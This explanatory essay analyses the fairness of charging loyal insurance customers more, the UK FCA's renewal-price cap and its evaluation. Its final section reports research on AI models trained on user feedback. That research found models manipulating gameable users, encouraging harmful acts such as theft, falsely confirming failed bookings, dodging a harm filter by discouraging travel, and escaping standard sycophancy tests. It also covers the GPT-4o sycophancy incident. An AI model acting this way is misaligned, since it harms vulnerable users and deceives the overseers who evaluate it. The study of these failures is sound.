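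Some philosophers question whether a deal that benefits both sides can be wrong. They argue that if an insurer may refuse a customer, insuring her cannot be worse than turning her away, provided both gain and nobody else is harmed. Even at £400, she may still be better off than with no insurance. Most theorists of exploitation doubt this argument. For an auditor, the relevant comparison is between £400 and the £330 the insurer could charge, since it has already chosen to insure her. The argument also does not apply to a hospital with a duty to treat or a health insurer that owes payment under a contract, because neither has the right to turn the person away.

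### Why the burden falls where it does

Kahneman and colleagues asked people about a landlord who learns that a tenant has taken a job nearby and is unlikely to move, and who then raises the rent by $40 a month more than he had planned. Of 157 people, 91% thought this unfair. Another group considered a landlord whose costs had risen and whose tenant lived on a fixed income and would have to move if the rent rose. In that case, 75% thought the increase acceptable. The second tenant seems to suffer more, so people were apparently objecting to the first landlord's reason for raising the rent. Kahneman and colleagues were only describing opinion, and people could be mistaken about the first landlord, but their agreement was unusually close to unanimous.

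The second premise can be true of a pricing model or a queue, even though neither has a reason in mind as a landlord does. It is true of them if the burden would move elsewhere once the person bearing it became more willing to object.

Intention matters more for blame than for unfairness. According to Benjamin Ferguson, whom the encyclopedia discusses, exploiters gain unfairly and believe, or ought to believe, that their gains wrong the other person. On this view, a manager with no reason to suspect that patient customers were waiting longer would not be exploiting them. The manager loses that defence after receiving an audit that shows the longer waits, and a manager who avoids finding out may be negligent. But the customers waited just as long in any case, so the service should correct the queue without first proving that anyone was to blame.

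Competition also makes it harder to assign blame. Some insurers told the FCA that if they stopped charging existing customers more, they could not compete with firms that continued. If this is true, it is a fair excuse for an individual insurer, but also a reason for a rule that binds all of them.

### Whether anyone could justify it to the person

The FCA suggests that firms ask whether they would be willing to explain and defend a pricing practice to customers and shareholders under public scrutiny. An insurer could write to a customer, "Your premium has gone up by £70 because houses in your street have flooded." She might be annoyed, but she could see the point. It would be much harder to write, "Your premium has gone up by £70 because we predict that you will not leave." That prediction explains why the insurer can charge her more, but it doesn't give her any reason to accept the increase.

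The insurer would also have to explain why she pays more so that another customer can pay less. The Financial Services Consumer Panel argued in *Fair Pricing in Financial Services* (2019), its response to the FCA's consultation, that discriminatory pricing breaches firms' existing duty to manage conflicts of interest fairly, including those between customers.

Taking advantage of a weakness is sometimes fine. A chess player who attacks a weak defence has done nothing wrong, because both players have accepted the rules of the contest. Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, argues for this reason that exploitation is not wrong by definition, although people usually find it shameful to exploit someone's vulnerability and degrading to have their own exploited.

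An insurer might argue, with some justification, that buying insurance is also a contest, since about 90% of the people in the FCA's survey believed that new customers paid less than comparable existing ones. But 35% of home customers also assumed that price rises reflected higher insurance costs, and someone who believes that has little reason to think she should haggle.

### Replies in defence of unequal burdens

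**Silence may show that the loss is small.** Suppose a customer knows she is losing *b* pounds and thinks an objection would succeed with probability *q*. If objecting takes *k* pounds' worth of time and trouble, she will keep quiet whenever *q* × *b*, her average gain from objecting, is less than *k*. If *k* is £20 and she thinks an objection has a one in four chance of success, she will put up with any loss up to £80. Her silence is therefore evidence of an upper limit on the loss, but that limit can be high. If she does not know about the loss, or thinks complaining is hopeless, her silence is no evidence of its size.

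Some customers knowingly pay more. UK Finance, a trade body for banks and other financial firms, told the FCA that customers consider more than price and that some want a firm they trust. In the FCA's data, home customers who preferred a trusted brand paid a median margin of 39%, against 28% for those who preferred a lower price. This difference may partly reflect well-known brands charging everybody more. If informed preference explained the higher margins, people who found switching most burdensome should have paid the most, but they did not.

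High margins on some customers may pay for low prices for others, which would be a good defence if the savings went to people who needed them. But customers on low incomes did not pay lower margins, and sometimes paid higher ones. The FCA also found little evidence that quiet customers had been compensated in advance through bigger first-year discounts, since less aware customers paid much the same first-year margins as similar customers who knew more.

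The FCA had data only on people who already had insurance, so it could not rule out that cheap introductory offers brought in people who would otherwise have gone without. Even if they did, an insurer that wanted to help poorer customers would need a reason to take the money from those least likely to notice instead of spreading the cost over everyone.

**Customers are free to shop around.** British law requires the FCA to take into account the principle that consumers should take responsibility for their decisions. A good reason for this principle is that people may take less care if they know others will cover the cost of their carelessness. But responsibility for a choice does not settle how much the choice may cost, and the philosopher Serena Olsaretti treats these as separate questions. Someone who forgets to compare quotes can fairly miss a discount, but that alone does not make it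 fair to charge her double. The defence is weaker still where a firm has made leaving difficult, as insurers did with auto-renewal.

**Equal prices would probably hurt people who switch regularly.** Suppose half of an insurer's customers shop around and pay £264 for cover that costs £300, while the other half pay £400. A single price that raised the same revenue would be £332, so each shopper would pay £68 more. The FCA observed that frequent switchers can pay low margins for years and contribute very little to insurers' expenses. They do not seem entitled to a below-cost price funded by other people's overpayments. Still, some of them are poor and put effort into finding those prices. If a single price also weakened competition, it might rise above £332 for everyone. That would be a reason to design an equal-price rule carefully, or even to do without one, but it would not make it fair to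 charge the other customers £400.

### Separating tolerance from preference

A person who keeps quiet may prefer the terms or may only be tolerating them, and the inequality above suggests how to tell which. She may be unaware of *b*, think *q* is low or find *k* too high. If she knows how others in her position are treated, and can object without effort or risk and be sure of success, then *k* is zero and *q* is 1. She will then keep quiet only if *b* is zero or less, meaning that the terms suit her at least as well as the alternative.

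As a working test, an unequal burden is unfair if the person bearing it would not accept the terms if she knew what others with the same need receive, and why, and could get the same by asking, at no cost and without fear of retaliation.

Hardly anybody would accept a higher price under these conditions. A customer who values the convenience of renewing would still rather renew for £330 than for £400, so the insurer cannot treat her decision to stay as a preference for paying more. If a difference fails the test, the person's silence cannot justify it. The difference may still be fair, but whoever runs the system needs another reason for it, such as a difference in cost.

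Replying takes a little effort, so asking people whether they object can distort the result. Suppose a shop suspects that some employees get most of the last-minute shift changes because they never refuse. It tells a random half of them that they can opt out by sending a confidential message, and 30% do. It exempts the other half unless they ask to keep taking the changes, and 10% ask. If the shop treats silence as agreement with the default, it will conclude from the first half that 70% are content with the changes, and from the second that 10% are. The true figure is probably in between, since some people in each half will not have bothered to reply. A shop that ran only the first trial could badly overestimate how many of these employees were content.

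### Hard cases

The first two premises seem to apply to a cinema that charges students less. Adults who are not students cost no more to seat, but they pay more because a high price is less likely to put them off. The third premise does not apply, because the cinema can post the discount at the till and explain that students tend to have less money. It could not offer this explanation if it secretly charged more to people who looked too shy to walk out. Starks and colleagues add that the discount lets some people see films they would otherwise have missed. A poor adult who is not a student could still reasonably complain about where the cinema draws the line.

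A worker who would choose night shifts even if he could have days by asking really does prefer them, but the fairness of his pay is a separate question. Suppose his colleagues get an extra £3 an hour for working nights and his manager offers him an extra £1, knowing that he will take it. He might prefer nights at that rate to days, but he would ask for the £3 if asking would get it. The manager can argue that nights are less of a burden to him, so he needs less compensation. But in Wertheimer's competitive market, the employer would pay every night worker, including those who would have accepted less, what it had to pay to fill the last place.

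Two people need the same hip operation equally urgently. One phones every week and has it after 10 weeks, while the other waits 30 weeks and says that others must need it more. He may mean it, but he is wrong, and the hospital should tell him so before it treats his patience as a choice. Even then, his answer might reflect low expectations. Kahneman and colleagues note that people tend eventually to accept any stable state of affairs, because alternatives stop coming to mind. If he knows all this and wants to give up his place, he can, but the hospital should not give it up for him by assuming that he doesn't mind.

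**A volunteer who always says yes.** *The dark side of generosity* (Stanley, Neck and Neck, 2023) found that managers were inclined to take unfair advantage of employees with a reputation for generosity. As with loyalty, each yes may strengthen the reputation that led to the request. Suppose ten food bank volunteers have 40 extra shifts to cover in a year, and one of them does 22. She may have been glad to do each one and still be dismayed by the total, so the test should cover the whole year's requests as well as each one. Stanley has cautioned against concluding that people should stop being loyal, since others value loyalty and often reward it (Duke Institute for Brain Sciences, *Managers exploit loyal workers over less committed colleagues*). If the organizer stopped asking the volunteer, she might lose something she enjoys, so it would be better to show her the tally and, next time,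 ask the other nine first.

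## Writing a rule against the loyalty penalty and checking that it worked

After the FCA concluded that price walking harmed customers, it had to write a rule that insurers could not easily get around. Most of its rules took effect in January 2022. Chan and colleagues, who evaluated them in July 2025, knew of no earlier attempt to equalize prices for new and existing customers with the same risk.

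The package has four parts. The main one caps the renewal price of home and motor insurance at what the insurer would charge the same person as a new customer. The second lets customers stop auto-renewal through any channel they could have used to buy the policy, so someone who bought online no longer has to telephone. This part covers most general insurance, but not private health or pet policies. The third, in force since October 2021, requires firms to check that their products offer fair value, including older products that earlier rules had left out. The fourth requires firms to send the FCA data on how their prices vary with customer tenure.

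### The equivalent new business price

The cap depends on a figure called the equivalent new business price, which is what the insurer would charge a renewing customer if they were new. The FCA's *ICOBS 6B Home insurance and motor insurance pricing* explains how to calculate it:

1. Start with everything the insurer knows about the customer's risk, including what it learned while the policy was running, such as data from a device that records driving.
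2. Find the price that a new customer with that risk would pay on the day the insurer prepares the renewal notice.
3. Assume that the customer arrives through the channel they first used, such as a particular price comparison site. If that channel has closed, use the one most common among new customers.
4. Subtract any discount, cashback, voucher or similar incentive that the customer would receive if they were new.

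If a new customer would pay £360 and receive a £40 voucher, the insurer can charge at most £320 for a renewal. Similar caps apply to add-ons, such as breakdown cover, and to the interest rate for paying monthly.

The calculation is a paired test that compares two customers who differ only in whether they already hold a policy. An auditor can repeat it by running a sample of renewals through the insurer's pricing system as if each customer were new, but must use the prices that applied when the insurer prepared each notice. Aviva's *What are the new FCA regulations about?* explains that the company makes the comparison about 30 days before a policy ends, so a customer who later finds a cheaper quote on its website has not necessarily found a breach.

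### Why deleting tenure would not be enough

A simpler rule would have told insurers to remove tenure from their pricing models, but a model can use other signs that a customer is unlikely to leave. Suppose an insurer removes tenure and then adds £50 for anyone who has let a policy renew without calling about the price. Only existing customers can have done that, so only they pay the £50. Under the cap, the insurer has to work out what the same person would pay as a new customer, which cannot include the £50, and charge no more than that at renewal, whichever input raised the price.

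Insurers also must not systematically discriminate by tenure when they calculate the equivalent new business price. This matters where the calculation leaves room for judgement. For example, an insurer may charge new customers less if they buy well before their cover starts. A renewing customer has no such purchase date, and the FCA lets the insurer decide what to assume instead. If the insurer treated every renewing customer as a last-minute buyer, each price might look defensible on its own, but comparing prices by tenure would show that renewing customers were charged more.

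Under the cap, competition for new customers also protects existing ones. An insurer that wants to charge £50 more at renewal has to charge similar new customers £50 more too, and many of them are comparing its price with its rivals'.

However, the rule still lets insurers set prices by how much they expect customers to tolerate. In answers to firms' questions, the FCA confirmed that insurers may charge different margins to different groups of new customers, including a lower margin to people they expect to leave soon. A customer the insurer expects to stay can therefore pay more from the first day and at every renewal. Customers could avoid this by comparing quotes, but quiet customers are the least likely to compare them.

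Once an insurer has sent a renewal notice that complies with the cap, it may still give a discount to a customer who rings up to haggle. The FCA forbids insurers to discourage long-standing customers from negotiating, but two people with the same risk and tenure can pay different prices because one of them objected.

### Complying in form only

An insurer could respect the cap on every policy and still charge loyal customers more. Chan and colleagues describe a strategy called brand cycling. Suppose a company sells home insurance under brand A for £300. Once A has enough customers, the company raises A's price to £400 and launches brand B with the same cover for £300. New and existing customers of A pay the same price, as the cap requires, but those who stay with A pay £100 more than those who move to B. When B has grown, the company can raise B's price and lower A's.

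In a variant called tiered pricing, the insurer renames its existing policy "Silver" or "Gold" and sells new customers a cheaper "Bronze" version. The comparison site Go.Compare reported that the number of "essentials" car policies, which cost less and cover less, almost tripled after January 2022. Insurers may have been getting around the rules, but household bills were also rising and many people wanted cheaper insurance. Chan and colleagues say that supervisors have to judge each case separately. To detect either strategy, an auditor would compare prices for the same risk across all of a company's brands and tiers, and check whether customers who stay gradually end up in the expensive ones.

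The FCA anticipated some forms of evasion. An insurer must not arrange to treat existing customers as new ones unless it can show that this is in the customers' best interests. The FCA can treat certain steps as evidence of a breach if their main effect on existing customers is a higher price. These include moving customers to another company in the same group and selling them a policy that is only superficially different.

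Incentives are harder to define. Insurers count a retail voucher when they calculate the cap, but not a toy or a chance to win back the premium. Firms asked the FCA about a free MOT, the annual roadworthiness test for British cars, that costs the insurer £30 but would cost the customer £60. If a new customer pays £400 and gets the test, the renewal cap is £370 or £340, depending on which value the insurer subtracts, and the rules don't specify which to use. The FCA told insurers to consider whether using the lower value would systematically disadvantage loyal customers, and to keep a record of how they decided.

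Policies that an insurer has largely stopped selling, known as closed books, have few or no new customers to compare existing customers with. The insurer must use the price of the most similar policy it still sells, adjusted only for differences in the cost of cover or service. If no policy is similar enough, there is no cap, and existing customers must rely on the general ban on discrimination by tenure.

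### Attestations and data returns

At first, a senior manager at each firm had to sign an annual attestation that the firm had followed the rules all year and that its pricing did not discriminate against long-standing customers. The FCA wanted the first attestations by 31 March 2022. A manager can sign in good faith without knowing about an error in the pricing system, so a signature is weak evidence about prices. But the requirement gave one named person a reason to ask about the firm's pricing, and the FCA investigated when a firm could not sign.

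The FCA's *Data Decommissioning (No 2) Instrument 2025* (2025) abolished the attestation from 1 August 2025. According to the FCA's *Handbook Notice No 132* (2025), all seven respondents on this point agreed with the change. They argued that the FCA did not need the attestation to monitor compliance and that other rules already made senior managers accountable.

The FCA has also cut back the data it collects. Its *Data Decommissioning Instrument 2026* ended three pricing returns from April 2026, two of them about closed books. The main returns still include closed-book policies but do not show them separately. Losing the separate figures matters because people in closed books are mostly long-standing customers and have the least protection from the cap. The FCA's *Regulatory Priorities* (2026) announced plans to consult on simplifying the pricing data further. Its *Simplifying the insurance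 rules* lists reporting on pricing practices among the subjects of rules that mostly took effect on 26 June 2026.

Firms still have to keep written records of how they satisfy themselves that they do not discriminate by tenure, and the FCA can ask to see them. The records include minutes of pricing committees and any analysis of whether similar customers pay different prices. The August 2025 version of the rules still required firms to give these records to the person responsible for the attestation, although the attestation no longer existed.

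### Price gaps before and after

For the evaluation, Chan and colleagues collected policy records from 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers, covering about 10% of each firm's customers from the start of 2019 to March 2024. In 2022 these firms had about 80% of the home market and 57% of the motor market.

| Average price | 2019–2021 | 2022–March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Home: new customers | £176.64 | £222.36 |
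| Home: renewing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 |
| Home: gap | Renewing customers pay £95.38 more | Renewing customers pay £49.17 more |
| Motor: new customers | £458.24 | £569.38 |
| Motor: renewing customers | £437.48 | £460.19 |
| Motor: gap | New customers pay £20.76 more | New customers pay £109.19 more |

The gap in home insurance nearly halved, but almost entirely because new customers paid about £46 more. Renewing customers paid only 49p less. However, these figures are not adjusted for inflation, and insurers' expected claims rose sharply over the period, so renewal prices would probably have risen without the rules.

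In motor insurance, the gap between what new and long-standing customers pay became five times as wide, and the FCA counts this as a success. Long-standing customers cost less to insure on average, so new customers should pay noticeably more once the loyalty penalty is gone.

The gap should match the difference in expected costs. An insurer could also widen it by overcharging new drivers, so margins are better evidence than the size of the gap. Before 2022, margins rose with tenure in both markets. Afterwards they rose much less steeply, though insurers still earned somewhat more on longer-standing customers.

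Part of what remains may be due to which customers stay. The FCA gives the example of an insurer that adds 20% to the expected claims of one group and 25% to those of another. Suppose the groups start equal in size, and half of the first group and 80% of the second renew each year. The average addition among new customers is 22.5%. After three renewals, the second group makes up about 80% of those left, and the average is 24%, although nobody's rate has changed. An auditor should therefore compare new and renewing customers within each group of customers that the insurer prices the same way.

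After controlling for characteristics such as age and location, Chan and colleagues still found some sets of policies on which margins rose with tenure. When supervisors investigated, they mostly accepted the firms' explanations or found technical errors, such as a system that failed to update a customer's details before calculating the price. They found a few misunderstandings of the rules but no deliberate evasion, and firms compensated the customers affected. These findings are reassuring about how firms apply the cap but less informative about brand cycling, which can raise prices without breaking the cap on any single policy.

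### Estimating what the rules caused

Average prices fell 6% to 12% in the first quarter of 2022, depending on the type of insurance, and then rose as repair costs and other prices went up. A simple before-and-after comparison could therefore make the rules look very good or very bad.

The usual solution is a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change in an unaffected group. Here the rules applied to every insurer, so Chan and colleagues compared insurance policies that had involved a lot of price walking with those that had involved little. If the rules lowered prices, prices should have fallen most where price walking had been heaviest.

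The FCA's *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies Technical Annex* (2025) sets out the method. The first step was to estimate the price-walking coefficient, the yearly rise in margin, for each group of similar policies. The second was to fit this equation to the prices of individual policies:

price = group effect + month effect + *β* × (price-walking coefficient × after)

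"After" is 1 for policies that began in 2022 or later and 0 for earlier ones. The group effect accounts for lasting differences between policies, and the month effect accounts for anything that changed all prices equally, such as general inflation. The last step was to multiply *β* by the fall in the average coefficient. For motor insurance, *β* was −247, and the published figures imply that the average coefficient fell by about 2.7 percentage points, which gives a reduction of £6.63 per policy (95% confidence interval £0.68 to £12.59).

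For home insurance, the analysis found no statistically significant effect on average prices. The effect may have been too small to detect, or there may have been none. Chan and colleagues suggest weaker competition as a possible reason, since the ten largest insurers had about 80% of the home market, compared with about 65% of the motor market.

The motor result is fragile. The FCA tried four other versions of the main regression, which treated extreme prices differently, added controls or used a simpler price-walking coefficient. All four estimated lower prices, but none of the estimates was statistically significant. The margin of error is also too narrow, because it doesn't account for the uncertainty in the price-walking coefficients, which are also estimates.

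The rules may also have changed prices for the comparison group. Suppose they led insurers to charge £5 less for policies with heavy price walking and £5 more for the rest. The method would find a relative fall of £10, even if the average customer paid the same as before. The FCA admits it cannot rule out such effects. Insurers that had never used price walking might have raised their prices once rivals stopped offering very cheap deals to new customers.

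The separate results for new and renewing drivers give some reason to suspect this. The FCA expected renewing customers to save money and new customers to lose their cheapest deals. But compared with policies that had little price walking, prices on heavily affected policies fell more for new drivers than for renewing ones. Higher prices in the comparison group could produce this result. Chan and colleagues left these estimates out of the main evaluation because they are hard to interpret.

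The estimate could also be too low. Many insurers told the FCA that they had changed their pricing before January 2022, so part of the effect may fall in the "before" period. On the other hand, prices on policies with heavy and light price walking had moved in parallel until the rules took effect, which supports the comparison. But the two groups were sold differently. Comparison sites sold 42% of the policies with above-average price walking and only 5% of the others, and the market on those sites might have changed after 2021 even without the rules.

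Britain has about 27.9 million motor policies, so a saving of £6.63 on each comes to £185 million a year. Over ten years, with later savings discounted at 3.5% a year, the total is about £1.6 billion, within a range of £163 million to £3.0 billion. This assumes that an effect estimated from just over two years of data will last. The FCA had forecast £2.5 billion for motor insurance, which is above the central estimate but within the range. It had also forecast £1.7 billion for home insurance, but the evaluation could not confirm any of that.

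These savings are averages, and Chan and colleagues had no data on customers' incomes or vulnerability, so they could not say who gained. The lower renewal prices may have gone to people who struggled to shop around or to wealthy people who had not bothered. Some of those who lost the cheap introductory deals may have been poor.

### Switching, quality and costs

The FCA expected two opposite effects on switching. Customers who wanted to leave would find it easier, while loyal customers would have less need to switch. The available measure was attrition, the share of policies not renewed with the same firm. Between 2020 and 2022, it fell from 26% to 25% in home insurance and rose from 39% to 40% in motor insurance. Newer customers left slightly more often and long-standing ones less often.

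Chan and colleagues infer that switching became easier and less necessary. The pattern is consistent with that inference but is weak evidence for it, because attrition does not show how long customers spent on the phone or why they left. New customers may have left more often because their prices had gone up.

The share of policies that renewed automatically by default rose from 54% to 70% in home insurance and from 74% to 77% in motor insurance. The share of customers who turned auto-renewal off also rose, from 15% to 17% in home and from 11% to 15% in motor. An easy opt-out helps those who use it, but most people keep the default, which makes the cap on renewal prices more important.

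An insurer could also make up for a lower price by offering worse cover. The evidence on this is mixed:

- Average claim payments stayed about the same until 2023, when unsettled claims make the figures unreliable.
- Limits on home insurance claims rose, mainly for long-standing customers.
- In motor insurance, the compulsory excess, the part of each claim that customers must pay themselves, went up.
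- Insurers did not remove common features, such as legal cover, from their standard policies. But a quarter of the sampled firms sold no "essentials" policies, so the sample may have missed some of the move to thinner cover.

Compliance cost small firms more than the FCA had forecast. Large firms (those with over £500 million in home and motor premiums) spent less than expected at first but more each year afterwards.

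| Average cost per firm | Forecast | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms, one-off | £2.2 million | £5.0 million |
| Small firms, each year | £0.3 million | £0.8 million |
| Large firms, one-off | £9.4 million | £6.3 million |
| Large firms, each year | £0.7 million | £1.2 million |

Only 11 firms reported their costs, and those with high costs may have been keener to do so.

### Other ways to write the rule

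Ireland chose a milder ban. Since July 2022, its central bank has forbidden insurers to charge home and car customers more at their second or later renewal than an equivalent customer renewing for the first time. Discounts for new customers remain legal, so an insurer can charge €300 in the first year and €400 at the first renewal, but it cannot keep adding to the margin after that. People who switch every year keep their cheap deals, and insurers can still use those deals to win customers from rivals. But someone who never switches still pays the extra €100 every year after the first. The Irish rule suits a regulator that mainly wants to stop very high prices, but one that objects to any charge for staying would be better served by the British rule.

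The 18 or more American states that ban price optimization restrict the reasons insurers can use to set a price. Their bulletins generally tell insurers not to base premiums on how a customer is likely to react to an increase. Unlike the British cap, this can protect new customers as well as existing ones. Where insurers must file their pricing plans in advance, a regulator can also stop a plan before anyone pays, as Maryland did with Allstate's. But the regulator has to find the forbidden reason in a complicated model, usually without seeing the price of each policy. A state could combine the two designs by banning the reason and requiring insurers to report margins by tenure and predicted chance of renewal.

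In August 2023, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission used the general law against misleading customers to sue two subsidiaries of the insurer IAG over loyalty discounts on home insurance. It alleged that they promised the discounts while using a model that set higher starting prices for customers who were likely to renew. If the starting price rises from $1,000 to $1,150, a customer with a 10% discount still pays $1,035. A case like this needs no new rule and can deal with past conduct. But it depends on what the insurer promised, so a company that charged loyal customers more without advertising a discount would be much harder to sue on this basis.

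Since November 2025, New York has generally required businesses that use an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price to disclose this next to the price. The law took effect after a federal judge dismissed a challenge by retailers, who argued that it violated their freedom of speech. It exempts insurers subject to the state's insurance law, so it doesn't address the loyalty penalty in insurance. In other industries, complying costs businesses little, the law doesn't ban discounts, and the notices may alert people who didn't know that prices were personalized.

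The New York notice does not show customers whether they are paying more or less than others, or by how much. Even a clearer notice would mainly help people who are ready to act on it. Most people in the FCA's survey already believed that loyal insurance customers paid more, yet millions overpaid. Disclosure would be more useful if the notice included the price a new customer would pay and let the existing customer get it with one click, but a company that already knows that price could charge it without requiring the click.

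## Choosing the feedback an AI model is trained on

The FCA could cap renewal prices because the right price was easy to state as whatever the insurer would charge a new customer. A company that trains an AI model to deal with customers cannot specify every answer in advance. Instead, it has people or programs score the model's answers and trains the model to score higher. If the customers do the scoring, the proxy objective is their approval, and the model can sometimes raise its score by misleading customers who will approve of the answer.

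### How training on user feedback works

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a model by letting it try things and making the highly scored ones more likely. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta applied it to the heart emoji that people can leave on a chatbot's messages:

1. The company picks a reaction that will count as success, in this case a heart.
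2. It collects real conversations and records which answers got one.
3. It trains a reward model to predict how likely any answer is to get a heart.
4. The chatbot writes several answers to the same prompt, and the reward model scores them.
5. Training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

Companies usually combine several scores. Meta gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7, safety 0.3 and the predicted heart up to 0.3.

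A chatbot reads the conversation before it answers, and sometimes a stored profile of the user too, so it can treat people differently. Suppose there are two kinds of user, who make up shares *s*₁ and *s*₂ of the total. They get answers *a*₁ and *a*₂ and give them ratings *r*₁ and *r*₂. The average rating is:

*s*₁ × *r*₁(*a*₁) + *s*₂ × *r*₂(*a*₂)

The answer a group gets affects only that group's part of the sum. If the model can tell the two groups apart, the average is highest when each group gets the answer it rates highest, even if that answer harms the group. A group's size affects how much that answer raises the average, and probably how quickly training finds it, but not which answer raises the average most.

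A user is gameable if a model can get positive feedback from them by behaving harmfully. Suppose that 2% of users are gameable and, on average, rate honest answers 0.3 and manipulative ones 0.9. The other 98% rate honest answers 0.8 and manipulative ones 0.3.

| How the model behaves | Rating from the 98% | Rating from the 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.790 |
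| Manipulates only gameable users | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.802 |
| Manipulates everyone | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.312 |

Manipulating everyone would sharply lower the score, but manipulating only the 2% raises it by 0.012. If a rating is the probability of a thumbs-up, a company would need about 9,000 ratings of each version to put that difference two standard errors from zero, and it would then conclude that the manipulative version was better.

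Manipulation can score higher on average even when it is uncertain who is gameable. If the model's estimate of the probability that someone is gameable is *p*, manipulation scores higher when 0.9*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) is more than 0.3*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*), which is true when *p* is above about 45%.

### The experiment with 2% of users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training really leads to such a strategy. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, and put it in four kinds of simulated conversation.

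| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | The user wants to carry on with something harmful, such as gambling | Encourage it |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user cannot see this | Say that the booking succeeded, or avoid mentioning the failure |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks |
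| Politics | The user asks a question that reveals their views | Agree, however extreme the views |

Other AI models played the users and rated the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on both, collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the process. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, suits this feedback because it uses separate good and bad examples rather than pairs of answers to the same prompt.

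At first, every simulated user was gameable, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit wondered about taking medicine from work and selling it. The trained model called her plan clever and told her to keep an eye on the inventory so nobody would notice.

Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic that every user would reward harmful advice, so they reran the therapy-style conversations with a mix of users. Some profiles described gameable users, who were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the rest described independent people. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group, while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else.

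Deleting the word "gullible" from the profiles would not have solved the problem, because a model can find other clues, just as an insurer can when it stops looking at tenure. In a follow-up with equal numbers of each kind of user, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target the users who liked red, faster than it had when the profiles mentioned gullibility. In another version, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

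### Fixes that only partly worked

Williams and colleagues first tried adding examples from public safety datasets to each round of training. This made little difference to the therapy-style conversations, even when 75% of the data were safety examples. One likely reason is that the two kinds of training hardly conflict, since a model can give safe answers to the prompts in a safety dataset and still give harmful ones to people who resemble the gameable users.

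They then had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. In three versions, it judged harm using a general instruction, a written set of principles or a five-point scale. In a fourth, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions was clearly best.

In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to discourage people from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. A traveller with a false confirmation will eventually find out and can complain, but one who has decided to stay at home has no reason to. The filter missed the discouragement even though its input included the failed booking and its instructions listed hiding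 errors from the user as an example of deception.

Filtering fell short for a different reason in the therapy-style and political conversations. The second model removed most of the harmful examples, but some borderline conversations got through, and training on those was enough to make the model's behaviour worse.

Standard tests detected little of this harm. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and one of toxic language. The scores often barely changed after training, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. When 2% of users had been gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety data improved the scores but did little for the people the model was harming. The test prompts were unlike messages from gameable users, so they rarely triggered the harmful behaviour. To detect the harm,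 a developer would have to test the model on conversations like those it was trained on and report the results for likely gameable users separately.

The model's written reasoning was not much help either. When a model trained with 10% gameable users was asked to explain its thinking before it answered, it almost always justified harmful answers as good for the user.

The same problems appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. But all of these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and the users were simulated. The booking tool failed every time, and in the advice setting a user who did the harmful thing usually enjoyed it. Feedback was also much more common than it would be for a company. One conversation in eight was labelled, while only about one in a thousand chatbot messages in Meta's data received a heart. Williams and colleagues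 reply that the danger requires only that a small minority of real people give feedback like this. Their experiments are good evidence that training can find and exploit such a minority, but they cannot show how often this happens.

### Evidence from real users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

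The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A new signal can do this with less than half of the total weight. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while users rate the flattering one 0.6 higher. If user ratings have a share *w* of the total weight, the flattering answer scores higher overall when 0.6*w* is more than 0.2(1 − *w*), which is true whenever *w* is more than a quarter.

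Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The update also did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and the company released it anyway. If training has taught a model to please people in ways that harm them, a trial that measures whether they are pleased will make the model look better. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

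This model was far more capable than Llama-3-8B and had real users. But OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account reports whether vulnerable people got worse answers than everyone else, so the case supports the general worry about user feedback more than the specific worry about targeting.

Meta's experiment isolates the effect of the feedback better, because Han and colleagues compared models that differed only in the weight given to hearts. In a trial with at least a million prompts for each model, the heaviest weight increased hearts by 28%, but helpfulness scores fell by 16%. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, since people often leave a heart at the end of a chat. The model also asked about half as many follow-up questions. For someone who had explained their problem badly, a question would probably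 have been more useful than a goodbye. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to search more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, or in which Claude made moral judgements or personal decisions for the user. These conversations got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

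The share was also above average when users had visibly come to believe something false. It was well below average when they had acted on Claude's words or judgements in ways that went against their own values, and many of these users said they regretted it. Ratings therefore seem to reflect only the harm that users have noticed. Sharma and colleagues could not tell how the same users would have rated a better answer, and some users may like to defer to Claude.

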